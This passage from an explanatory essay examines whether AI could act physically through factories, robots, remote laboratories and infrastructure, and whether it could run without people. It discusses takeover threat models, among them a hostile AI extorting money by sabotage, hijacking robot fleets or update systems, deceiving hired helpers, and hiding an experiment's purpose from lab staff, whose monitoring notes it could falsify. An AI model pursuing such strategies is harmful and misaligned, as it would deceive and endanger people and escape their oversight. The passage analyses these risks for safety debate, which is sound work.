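chance of stopping it = 1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

Now suppose somebody wants the factory to make a new product and has a 97% chance of setting up each of its 100 machines correctly. The chance that all 100 are right on the first attempt is 0.97^100, or about 5%. They can try again, but each attempt takes time and materials.

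Engineers can make the factory harder to stop by adding backup machines. If every machine has a backup, and the intruder has an independent 3% chance of disabling each machine and each backup, the chance of stopping the factory falls from 95% to about 9%. Backups don't help if a machine and its backup run the same software and share the same flaw, because an intruder who can disable one can disable the other the same way.

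AI can do useful work through control systems when the owners of those systems want it to. In 2018 Google let an AI system directly adjust the cooling equipment in its data centres, within limits that the operators set, and said that this cut the energy used for cooling by about 30%. The system ran existing machines better, but it couldn't have built a new cooling plant. Likewise, an AI that took over a factory's controllers could make roughly what the factory already makes, for as long as people delivered materials and fixed the machines.

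Claiming that an AI could cause a blackout therefore requires far fewer assumptions than claiming that it could remake the physical world. A blackout could also harm the AI, since its own computers need electricity. Destruction may still be useful to an AI that wants to build something, because it can demand money to stop. DarkSide could only disrupt a pipeline, but the owner paid it $4.4 million. An AI could spend that much on computers and workers if it managed to keep the money. The FBI traced DarkSide's payment and recovered most of the bitcoin within about a month.

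## Robots: the comparison taken literally

The brain-and-arm comparison fits a robot better than anything else an AI can act through. Like a water pump, a robot can't refuse an order, but unlike a pump, it can do jobs its makers never thought of.

### From an instruction to a movement

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. To get a robot to act on a new request, developers usually stack three layers of software, with the slowest at the top. Gemini Robotics is a typical example, and Google DeepMind has published a good deal about how it works.

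The top layer is a planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that talks with people, processes video from the robot's cameras and splits a request into steps. If somebody asks for a tidy room, one step might be to put the watering can in the green bin. The planner passes that step to another program, follows the robot's progress and decides when to start the next one. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the planner can handle jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, or roughly one decision a second. Its timing is about as coarse. In Hansen and Xu's test of how well it finds the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average.

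The middle layer is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. Large models are too slow to do this one movement at a time. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on the first version, describes DeepMind's solution, in which a model in a data centre answered each query in under 160 milliseconds and a smaller program on the robot turned the answer into a batch of commands. It took about 250 milliseconds to get from camera to command, and the robot received 50 commands a second, so each batch had to contain at least a dozen.

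Batches also explain some of the high speeds that researchers report. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), which describes another two-speed design, gives a theoretical rate of 117.7 commands a second. But the model predicts eight commands at a time, so it takes in a new view of the scene fewer than 15 times a second.

The bottom layer consists of controllers that drive the motors and keep the robot from falling over. *CLIFT* (2026) describes this arrangement on a humanoid robot that uses a version of Gemini Robotics small enough to run on an onboard computer. The AI model sets target angles for the arms and hands, but only a speed and direction for the legs. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. The AI model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and doesn't plan again until the robot has finished. Motor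 controllers are far faster; the arms made by the German company Franka, which DeepMind also uses, can take a new command every thousandth of a second.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this separation lets a slow model guide a robot continuously without running again for every command. But the boundaries between the layers can move. SiliconANGLE reports that the action model in Gemini Robotics 2 adjusts a humanoid's centre of gravity to make falls less likely, which overlaps with the balance controller's work.

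An AI in a data centre can therefore run a robot on another continent. A network delay of a tenth of a second hardly affects a program that plans a second or more ahead. Cutting the connection would leave that robot without instructions, but it wouldn't stop a robot that runs its whole model on board.

### How much an arm does by itself

Living bodies also divide up the work of controlling movement, so a human arm isn't simply a tool that the brain operates. If a glass starts to slip, the fingers tighten about 70 milliseconds later, before the person could decide to act. An arm muscle that is suddenly stretched contracts after about 30 milliseconds, because the signal only has to travel to the spinal cord and back. Muscles and tendons are also springy, so they resist a push without any nerve signal.

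The spinal cord can control some movement without the brain. Cats with severed spinal cords can learn to walk on a treadmill with their hind legs and match their pace to the belt, although the brain can't send commands to those legs. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and Germán Sumbre and colleagues showed in 2001 that a severed arm extended almost normally when stimulated electrically. Some movement doesn't even need nerves. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a pair of mechanical legs that walked down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer, because their shape and weight produced the steps.

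A mind can thus be slow and far away and still use a body well, provided that the body looks after its own balance and grip. But it can't make up for fingers that feel nothing. An object that falls for t seconds drops

distance = ½ × 9.8 × t² metres

A falling glass would drop about two and a half centimetres in the 70 milliseconds that human fingers take to tighten. It would drop about 30 centimetres in the 250 milliseconds that the first Gemini Robotics needed to respond to its cameras, and a cleverer planner would not shorten that delay.

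### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and we find it hard.

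Seeing and walking have since become much easier for machines. Programs can recognise almost any household object in a photograph, and robots can run, climb stairs and do backflips. Hands have improved less. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates that DeepMind reported for Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik. The robot used one make of hand for picking things up and a more dexterous one for the other tasks:

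| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking something up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking something up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Dustpan | 32% |

Screwing in a bulb is much harder than unscrewing one, presumably because the robot has to line up the thread and notice when it catches.

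In November 2026, DeepMind released an action model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable yet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates rose by 30 to 100%, depending on the type of task. A robot whose success rate on a task doubled from 36% to 72% would still fail more than one time in four.

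The same model succeeded 96% of the time at one narrow job. It controlled an Apollo 2 robot that picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order needed on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. However, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) adds that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts or how long the trial lasted.

The paradox may come from a lack of data as well as from evolution. Nobody has kept a record of what fingers feel as they tie a knot, so robots have no equivalent of the writing that language models learn from. Robots have learned to walk largely in simulation, where a program can get years of practice in a day. Walking is fairly easy to simulate because feet meet the ground in simple ways, but handling a plastic bag is harder because the bag can crumple in so many ways. If a lack of data is the main problem, the paradox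 should keep shrinking as companies collect more data.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much the company's Claude models help people with little or no experience of robotics. Eight such people, all Anthropic employees, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Each team first steered its robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to the robot and write a program for steering it. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

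The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting to the robot and reading data from the robot's sensors. The other team rejected the easiest method because of wrong information online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

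One robot caused some alarm when the team with Claude told it to walk at a metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

Two teams are a tiny sample. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it was probably at a greater disadvantage than most people would have been.

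In a follow-up also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) removed the human teams. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first instruction, and approved Claude's commands and each move to the next task. Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest, in three trials. On the four tasks both teams had completed, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Ten months earlier, the best Claude model had got stuck connecting to the robot when it worked alone. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics in between.

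This matters for the wider argument because an AI can't use a machine to act in the world unless it can work out how to connect to it. Getting unfamiliar equipment to respond used to take hours, which gave some protection. Opus 4.7 needed only minutes, although somebody still had to plug in the cable.

Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using the handheld controller managed this with some practice, by watching where the ball went and adjusting the next nudge. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Few mathematicians could have done that, while most small children can push a beach ball where they want it, so Moravec's paradox hasn't disappeared.

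### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, tested the planning layer by itself. The robot was essentially a robot vacuum with a camera, so it did not have to grip or handle objects. A language model could tell it to drive a certain distance, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on a map or return to its charger. The model could also exchange messages with people on Slack, an office chat service.

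The robot's overall job was to help someone who had asked for the butter. The company's forum post *LLM robots can't pass butter* explains that the researchers split this into five smaller tasks, each testing a different skill. For comparison, people steered the robot from a computer, using the same commands as the models. The people scored 95% on average, and the best model scored 40%. The models had the most trouble with planning routes of several steps and with social understanding. Models with extra training for robotics did no better than general ones.

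Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones can take over more of a robot's work. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) collects and analyses attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 12 sets of tests, some with real robot arms and others in simulation. The model decided where to move the robot's gripper and how far to open it, with no separate action model. It had no training or worked examples for the particular tasks. It had to write down the intended result of each movement so that a critic could judge whether the movement had worked.

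Failed movements were common, but GPT-6 Astra recovered from 57.7% of them before the attempt ended, for example by gripping an object again after dropping it. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed movement. Attempts with one or two failed movements succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for attempts with none.

Most of the failures involved gripping, lining things up or bumping into objects. Only 0.2% came from acting on the wrong object or type of object, or in the wrong order. But Du and colleagues judged each movement against the intention that the model had written down, so if the model planned to pick up the wrong cup and then did so, the movement wouldn't count as a mistake of this kind. The critic was also GPT-6 Astra, although it agreed closely with human labels on a set of 400 actions.

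GPT-6 Astra sends a command, the robot carries it out, and then the model receives new pictures. This is fast enough for handling a cup that stays on a table, but the robot would still need its faster layers to walk or catch a ball. Even so, Du and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT-6 Astra did better than models built for robots. An AI company may therefore make a system that is good at running robots without intending to.

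### The robots that exist now

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about five million industrial robots are in use, more of them in China than anywhere else. Most repeat a single job, such as spraying car bodies. Humanoids are still rare. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Shipments would then be doubling about every five months, but 82,000 is still fewer than two humanoids for every hundred industrial robots.

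Wheeled and flying robots are more numerous than humanoids. In July 2025, Amazon said it had a million robots in its warehouses, and it introduced an AI model to coordinate their movements. Waymo was running about 2,500 driverless taxis that November. American owners had registered more than 800,000 drones with the aviation authorities, and Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025.

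Software already directs most of these machines, but one AI couldn't necessarily direct them all. A typical factory arm stands behind a fence with a tool for one job, and may have no internet connection. A small drone can fly for perhaps half an hour, and an attack drone works only once. An AI that took over an industrial robot could make it ruin the cars it was painting or hurt somebody nearby, but the robot couldn't leave the building.

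Connected vehicles are closer to the kind of arm that would worry people. They can go almost anywhere, and their makers can change their behavior remotely. In December 2023 Tesla updated the driver-assistance software in about two million American cars over the internet to satisfy safety regulators. Anyone who gained control of a manufacturer's update system could reach its whole fleet in the same way, so the security of that system matters more than the number of cars. Researchers have shown that AI-run robots can be misused, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a public test of how well they resist it.

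### Software or hardware

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. They point to recent progress from training robot-controlling AIs in sped-up simulations. They expect a sufficiently clever AI to take over robot bodies by hacking or by deceiving people, if companies haven't already put it in charge of them. The longer it takes to build such an AI, the more robots will be available to it.

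The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is much more doubtful. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that skilled hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and robot hands have nothing comparable. Many companies hope that humanoids will learn from videos of people at work, but a video doesn't record how hard the fingers press or what they feel. Brooks describes an experiment in which somebody took about four times as long to light a match after their fingertips were numbed, even though their brain and muscles were the same.

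This disagreement affects how suddenly robots could become dangerous. A company can copy a better program to every suitable robot overnight. If the robots need better hands, factories have to build the hands first, which takes years and is hard to do unnoticed.

One way to settle the question for a particular job is to let a person operate the robot. The gap between what people can do and what an AI-run robot can do then splits into two parts:

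hardware gap = score of a person using their own body − score of a person operating the robot

software gap = score of a person operating the robot − score of an AI operating the robot

On Butter-Bench, people operating the robot scored 95%. If we assume that they would have scored 100% without the robot, the hardware gap was 5 points and the software gap was 55. Project Fetch supports a similar conclusion, though without numbers. People could use a handheld controller to make the robot dog nudge the ball home, and a more experienced robotics researcher later wrote a program that fetched it automatically. The robot dog's body was therefore good enough, but it needed a better program.

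These figures can overstate the hardware gap, because a person may struggle with controls that a good program would handle. But they may also understate it, because Butter-Bench and Project Fetch used tasks that need no fingers. Brooks's match example is a better guide to the tasks in DeepMind's table, such as tying a rubbish bag. Rachman and colleagues also say that mechanical hands fall far short of human ones. Better sensors would improve the software too, since developers can't train a model on touch data until they have robots that can sense touch.

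Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem to be right about driving, flying and simple lifting, and Brooks about delicate work with the hands. An AI that wanted to cause damage could manage with robots that drive or fly. Brooks's argument is more reassuring about an AI that would have to repair power stations or build more robots, because much of that work requires good hands.

### Reliability and the off switch

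Much current thinking about robot safety starts with reliability. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot acting as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years, though three years ago he would have said this would probably not happen in his lifetime.

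Unreliability would limit a hostile AI too, because small chances of failure add up over many steps. A new factory line with 100 machines rarely works first time for the same reason. If a job takes 300 movements, each with an independent 1% chance of ruining it, the chance of finishing is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the AI could recover from 57.7% of its failures, as GPT-6 Astra did in the tests, only 0.42% of movements would ruin the job, and the chance of finishing would rise to about 28%. To finish 95% of the time, the robot would need to limit unrecoverable failures to about one in 5,800 movements.

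DeepMind's safety measures have several layers, some of them in the planner. Parada describes a test of whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when unsure. Hansen and Xu found that the planner also stopped a humanoid when somebody came close and restarted it only when the area was clear.

These measures should prevent many accidents, but they rely on the planner being trustworthy. If the planner were the danger, people would need protection that it couldn't override, such as a limit on force built into the motors or a separately wired emergency stop. Factory robots have had emergency stops for decades. In Project Fetch, the organiser could pick up the robot and switch it off.

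Switching off a large humanoid is harder. A factory arm can lock in position when it loses power, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over and may hit the person who switched it off. Size makes this worse, because doubling a robot's height makes it eight times as heavy if its shape and materials stay the same. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from any full-sized walking robot.

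## Laboratories that work to remote instructions

Laboratory robots do easier work than a humanoid robot tying a rubbish bag. They mostly move drops of liquid between rigid plastic trays, so they need neither balance nor sensitive fingers. Some companies let customers run such laboratories over the internet, and others make biological molecules to a customer's design and post them. An AI with no body could use these services as its arm.

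### The mail-order scenario

Yudkowsky (2008) described how a superintelligence might do this in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his scenario, the AI emails designs for molecules to companies that make them to order. It then uses money or deception to get somebody to mix the delivered molecules, without telling them what the mixture is for. The mixture forms a crude molecular-scale machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI no longer needs human help.

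Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could work out how proteins fold. (A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does.) For an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, that week would be equivalent to about 19,000 years of human thinking. He admitted that he had only imagined the scenario, and said that a smarter mind might find a better way.

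Nick Bostrom reprinted the scenario six years later in *Superintelligence*, and he too told readers not to give much weight to the details. In 2022 Yudkowsky called a deadlier version his "lower-bound model", meaning the least that a sufficiently powerful AI could do. In 2025 *If Anyone Builds It* reduced the idea to one sentence, saying that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

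In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that only predicts protein shapes, became accurate enough to replace many laboratory measurements. Scientists have used it ever since, but nobody has built a molecular factory, so the first step, protein folding, evidently wasn't the main obstacle. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about a superintelligence.

According to *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, many readers find molecular factories so far-fetched that they dismiss the danger of AI altogether. The essay therefore assumes that such technology is impossible and argues that an AI's speed, memory and planning could still make it dangerous. Even without a molecular factory, an AI could use a laboratory to do harm with ordinary biology, though Sotos expects people to do that first.

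### Why an AI would still need experiments

*Contra EY*, a 2022 forum post arguing against Yudkowsky, accepts that an AI might be far cleverer than all of humanity but denies that it could skip trial and error. Moderna made the first batch of its covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but by the post's count that type of vaccine had taken 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. The Wright brothers needed four years to build an aeroplane that flew, and mass production took another 23. People invent things quickly when others have done the groundwork, and nobody has done the groundwork for a molecular factory. The post concludes that an AI would depend on human hands for at least 30 years.

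That figure is the weakest part of the argument. The number of years an invention took is a poor guide to how many experiments it needed. The post lists the 63 years between an early submarine and the first one to sink a warship, but one commenter points out that hardly anybody was under pressure to build submarines for much of that time. Other inventions had to wait for better materials or more money.

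The post also considers an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed along with us, and so doesn't need to replace human workers first. It argues that people could already carry out some of the possible attacks without AI, and that the others would need decades of trials. The same commenter objects that the first point ignores large differences in speed and scale. For example, a person can work out a million digits of pi by hand, but hardly anyone would.

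The better part of the objection is that matter reacts at its own speed and that nobody can calculate everything in advance. A physicist who writes as titotal made this case in 2023. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a molecule, but the work of solving it exactly multiplies with each added electron. Suppose a computer represents space as a coarse grid of 1,000 points. It needs 1,000 numbers to describe one electron. It needs a million for two, because each position of the first can go with any position of the second. For the ten electrons in a single water molecule it needs

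1,000^10 = 10^30 numbers

which is more than all the world's computers could store. Chemists use approximations instead. These work well for some substances and badly for others, and often only an experiment can tell the chemist which.

AlphaFold got round this problem by learning from about 170,000 protein structures that people had measured over half a century. So even the most famous case of a computer replacing experiments depended on many earlier ones. But nobody has to do those experiments again, and an AI can learn from the results for free. *Contra EY* also lists things that AlphaFold couldn't do in 2022, such as showing how a protein fits together with other kinds of molecule. In 2024, DeepMind released a version that could do this.

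### Rounds and weeks

Scientists usually work in rounds. They design some experiments, run them, study the results and design the next ones. If every round takes the same time, then

total time = number of rounds × (thinking time + experiment time)

Suppose a project needs 40 rounds, and each takes a week of thinking and a week in the laboratory. People would need 80 weeks. By Amdahl's law, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over 40 weeks, because the laboratory work alone takes 40.

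An AI that thinks *better* could still finish sooner by learning more from each result. If it needed only ten rounds, it could finish in ten weeks, at a week per round. This is the main reply to the trial-and-error objection. Yudkowsky's 19,000 years of thinking would matter only as far as they reduced the number of rounds.

Better models already reduce the number of trials needed in some fields. In 2023 researchers at the University of Washington tested RFdiffusion, an AI program that designs small proteins to attach to a chosen target. About 19% of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method. A laboratory therefore had to test about five designs on average to find a good one, down from about 500. A designer can also avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to predict, as a comment on *Contra EY* suggests, even if the result is clumsier.

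Running experiments in parallel can save rounds too. Suppose a chemist wants to know how much salt a mixture can take before it stops working, and there are a million possible amounts. Testing one amount at a time and halving the range after each result takes 20 rounds. Running 999 tests at once cuts the range to a thousandth each round, so the chemist can finish in two. That takes 1,998 tests instead of 20, so it makes sense only if tests are cheap.

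Some rounds can't start until others finish, however many machines a laboratory owns. In the mail-order scenario, each machine builds the next one, so nobody can test the third machine before the second exists. If a step fails for a reason the AI didn't foresee, every later step is delayed while the AI finds out why.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

Chemists began connecting language models to laboratory equipment in 2023. At Carnegie Mellon University, a system called Coscientist used GPT-4 to look up a well-known type of reaction, write the code for a liquid-handling robot and make the product. People carried the trays from one machine to another. *GPT-Lab* (2023) describes a similar system in which the model was often wrong, so its builders had to add automatic checks and make the model try again.

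OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a far larger trial in February 2026. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 directed experiments at Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, a method that adds DNA and other ingredients to the contents of burst cells. The test protein was harmless and easy to measure because it glows green.

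GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each mixture. Robots combined them in trays with 384 tiny wells, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 trays containing 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project tested over 36,000 mixtures in over 580 trays.

The cost of the ingredients fell by 40%, from $698 per gram of protein, the best earlier result, to $422. The mixtures also made 27% more protein per litre. Brian Buntz questions the cost comparison in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (2026), noting that the earlier team had reported a cost of only $55 per gram. That figure leaves out the DNA and the cell contents, which make up more than 90% of the total. Calculated the same way, Smith and colleagues' cost was $26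 per gram.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's thinking. The first big jump came in the fourth round, after the researchers had given the model internet access, a computer, more detailed data and the earlier team's paper, and Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the cell contents. Nobody ran the same laboratory with human designers or a simpler program for comparison. The trial is good evidence that a model can direct large-scale experiments, but it is only weak evidence of how many rounds better thinking saves.

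Six incubations of 20 hours add up to five days, or under 3% of the six-month project. The rest took so long because the laboratory couldn't process every tray at once and was sometimes busy with other work, and because the staff needed time to buy ingredients and solve problems. The last three rounds took two months, half as long as the first three. Reaction speed was far from being the limit for this kind of chemistry, and more robots or better organisation could have shortened the project a great deal, though they wouldn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a year.

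### What people did by hand

Smith and colleagues say that people mostly prepared materials and loaded and unloaded them. Their account of the project includes a good deal more:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that the machines followed. GPT-5 could only fill in the ingredients and amounts.
- When copies of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several of them, because some were forming solids or were difficult for the machines to dispense accurately.
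- People bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 asked for, if they could find them on sale. They couldn't get most of the enzymes it wanted.
- The $422 figure comes from tests in small tubes, which people did by hand. The same mixtures made much less protein in the robots' trays.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also acknowledges that such work still needs experienced operators. Of the 52 people who signed the paper, 46 worked for Ginkgo. Many of them had presumably built the laboratory or its software, which future projects can reuse, but this project still involved far more people than a couple of assistants.

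GPT-5 made few mistakes that reached the robots. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out, and only two of the 480 trays had serious flaws. In one, an error in converting units left every well with nothing but two kinds of sugar. The recipes didn't work equally well for every protein. When the researchers tried one of the best on 12 other proteins, they detected nine, and only six in large amounts.

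### Newer models and other laboratories

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models seem to make better first guesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that general-purpose models designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and that laboratory tests found evidence of attachment for all five. In 2023, designing such proteins required a program built for that purpose.

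Models can also help scientists choose which experiment to do. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a report from researchers who study immune cells. They gave GPT-5 Pro results from their laboratory, and it suggested an explanation and further tests that held up. They thought having it earlier would have saved them a lot of time. That is encouraging, but they already knew how the work had turned out, so they could recognise good suggestions more easily than scientists in the middle of a project can.

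Other groups search existing data for answers. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes how thousands of agents worked in parallel to search measurements from millions of brain cells. They found promising leads, which scientists still have to test. Running more copies of an AI can expand this kind of search almost without limit, and only testing the leads takes laboratory time.

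Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and unclear images, which rarely appear in published papers, so OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor but that models still have weaknesses. A model that misreads the results of one round of experiments will design the next round badly, however fast it works.

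At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab works about a hundred times as fast as a human researcher. In 2023 its team announced that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later published a correction. When the robots jam or run out of powder at night, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem remotely. An AI could send the commands for a remote fix itself, but a spilled sample may need somebody in the room.

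### Keeping an experiment secret

The people in a laboratory can also notice what an AI is doing. One commenter on *Contra EY* thinks an AI with willing human help could do research much faster than people, but a need for secrecy might slow it down. Each extra round of laboratory work gives somebody another chance to become suspicious, so a model that needs fewer rounds would be both faster and harder to catch.

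An AI that runs a company's approved research can do its experiments openly and hide only their purpose. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 wrote notes on its results and its reasons for each new idea. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of the company, called first seeing such an entry "the really wild moment" (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*). Notes like these help staff find honest mistakes, but they are much less useful for catching deliberate deception, because the model writes them.

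The checking program gives firmer protection, because it limited GPT-5 to a list of ingredients. But during the project GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additions to the list, and the staff bought and added the ones they could. That was sensible for a harmless protein, though each purchase slightly widened the model's choice of ingredients.

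## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

GPT-5 could run experiments at Ginkgo only because people stocked the laboratory and repaired its machines. AI systems also depend on people for their electricity and computers. This gives sceptics a better argument than AI's lack of a body. They can grant that an AI might do great harm through hired people or hacked machinery, but argue that this would be self-defeating, because the AI would soon stop working without the people who maintain it.

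In his 2023 essay for Understanding AI, under the heading "AI needs us more than we need it", Timothy B. Lee argued that AI couldn't keep itself running without people. Electricity and the internet depend on large staffs who constantly fix things, though most of us think of both as automatic. Lee wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly fail, along with any AI connected to it. Robots couldn't take over, since hardly any can mend a power line or replace a failing server, and people have to repair the robots too.

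### The jobs an AI would have to take over

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, robots and factories that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that knows how to run a power station through robots still depends on people if people run all the power stations. Cotra expects the gap between being able to do such work and actually doing it to close within a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate whatever they can.

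Some of the main jobs are much more urgent than others. The times below are rough guesses that assume everybody stops work at once.

| Job | How long an AI might last without it | What makes it hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Running power stations and supplying their fuel | Hours to weeks | Stations differ, and fuel comes by rail, ship and pipeline |
| Replacing failed servers and cooling pumps | Months | Fiddly connections, though the work is indoors and repetitive |
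| Mending power lines and fibre-optic cables | Months | Faults turn up on poles, in trenches and in crawl spaces |
| Repairing robots and making their parts | Months | Robots contain many small, precise parts |
| Making chips | Years | Extremely complicated machines, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Mining and refining raw materials | Years | Mines are scattered around the world |

Replacing servers looks easiest, because the owner of a data centre can design the racks to suit a robot. Making chips looks hardest. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange between Cotra and Lee published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which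 settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because chips are in such demand that automating their production would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that wages limit chip production and suspects that most routine work in the factories is already automatic.

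The second reply depends on how long the AI's existing chips would last. Suppose the power stays on and 10% of the remaining chips fail each year. Half would still work after six and a half years, and about 12% after 20. An AI that could relearn chip-making in five years would survive, while one that needed several decades would have almost no working chips left. A slowly shrinking AI population wouldn't meet Cotra's definition, but it might survive long enough to start growing again.

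### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee says 20 years is the earliest that sounds plausible to him, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee reasons from machines he has reported on. Six years before the exchange, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well, and Starship has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have them. Lee suspects that repairs and human help use up too much of a small profit. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

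These are good reasons not to extrapolate from a demonstration. But a lunch-delivery company serves students who could walk to the café instead. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looked at wartime industries and found that production can grow much faster when buyers are desperate. Ukraine's production of small attack drones began in workshops, without ordinary factories, and rose to more than two million a year. A drone is far simpler than a robot that can repair a power station, so the comparison supports Cotra's argument only a little.

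Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether robots most need better brains or better bodies. Cotra thinks brains are the main problem. Lee, like Rodney Brooks, doubts that robot hands are good enough, and he worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out within a week isn't worth buying.

It might still be worth having for an AI with no people to call on. What matters then is

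share of robot work spent on repairs = work needed per repair / work done between breakdowns

If a robot works for seven days between breakdowns and each repair takes one robot-day, including the time to make the parts, repairs use up a seventh of the robots' work. If each repair takes seven robot-days, no work is left for running power stations. A fleet could therefore have work left over after repairs and still be much too expensive for any business that can hire a person, so companies would have had little reason to build one before the AI needed it.

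Lee's other main argument is that jobs robots can nearly do would still need people. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1%. The same goes for logging, work on telephone poles and many other jobs, so the people can't all live in one place. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation might manage with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more people, probably tens of millions if they did the physical work under an AI's direction.

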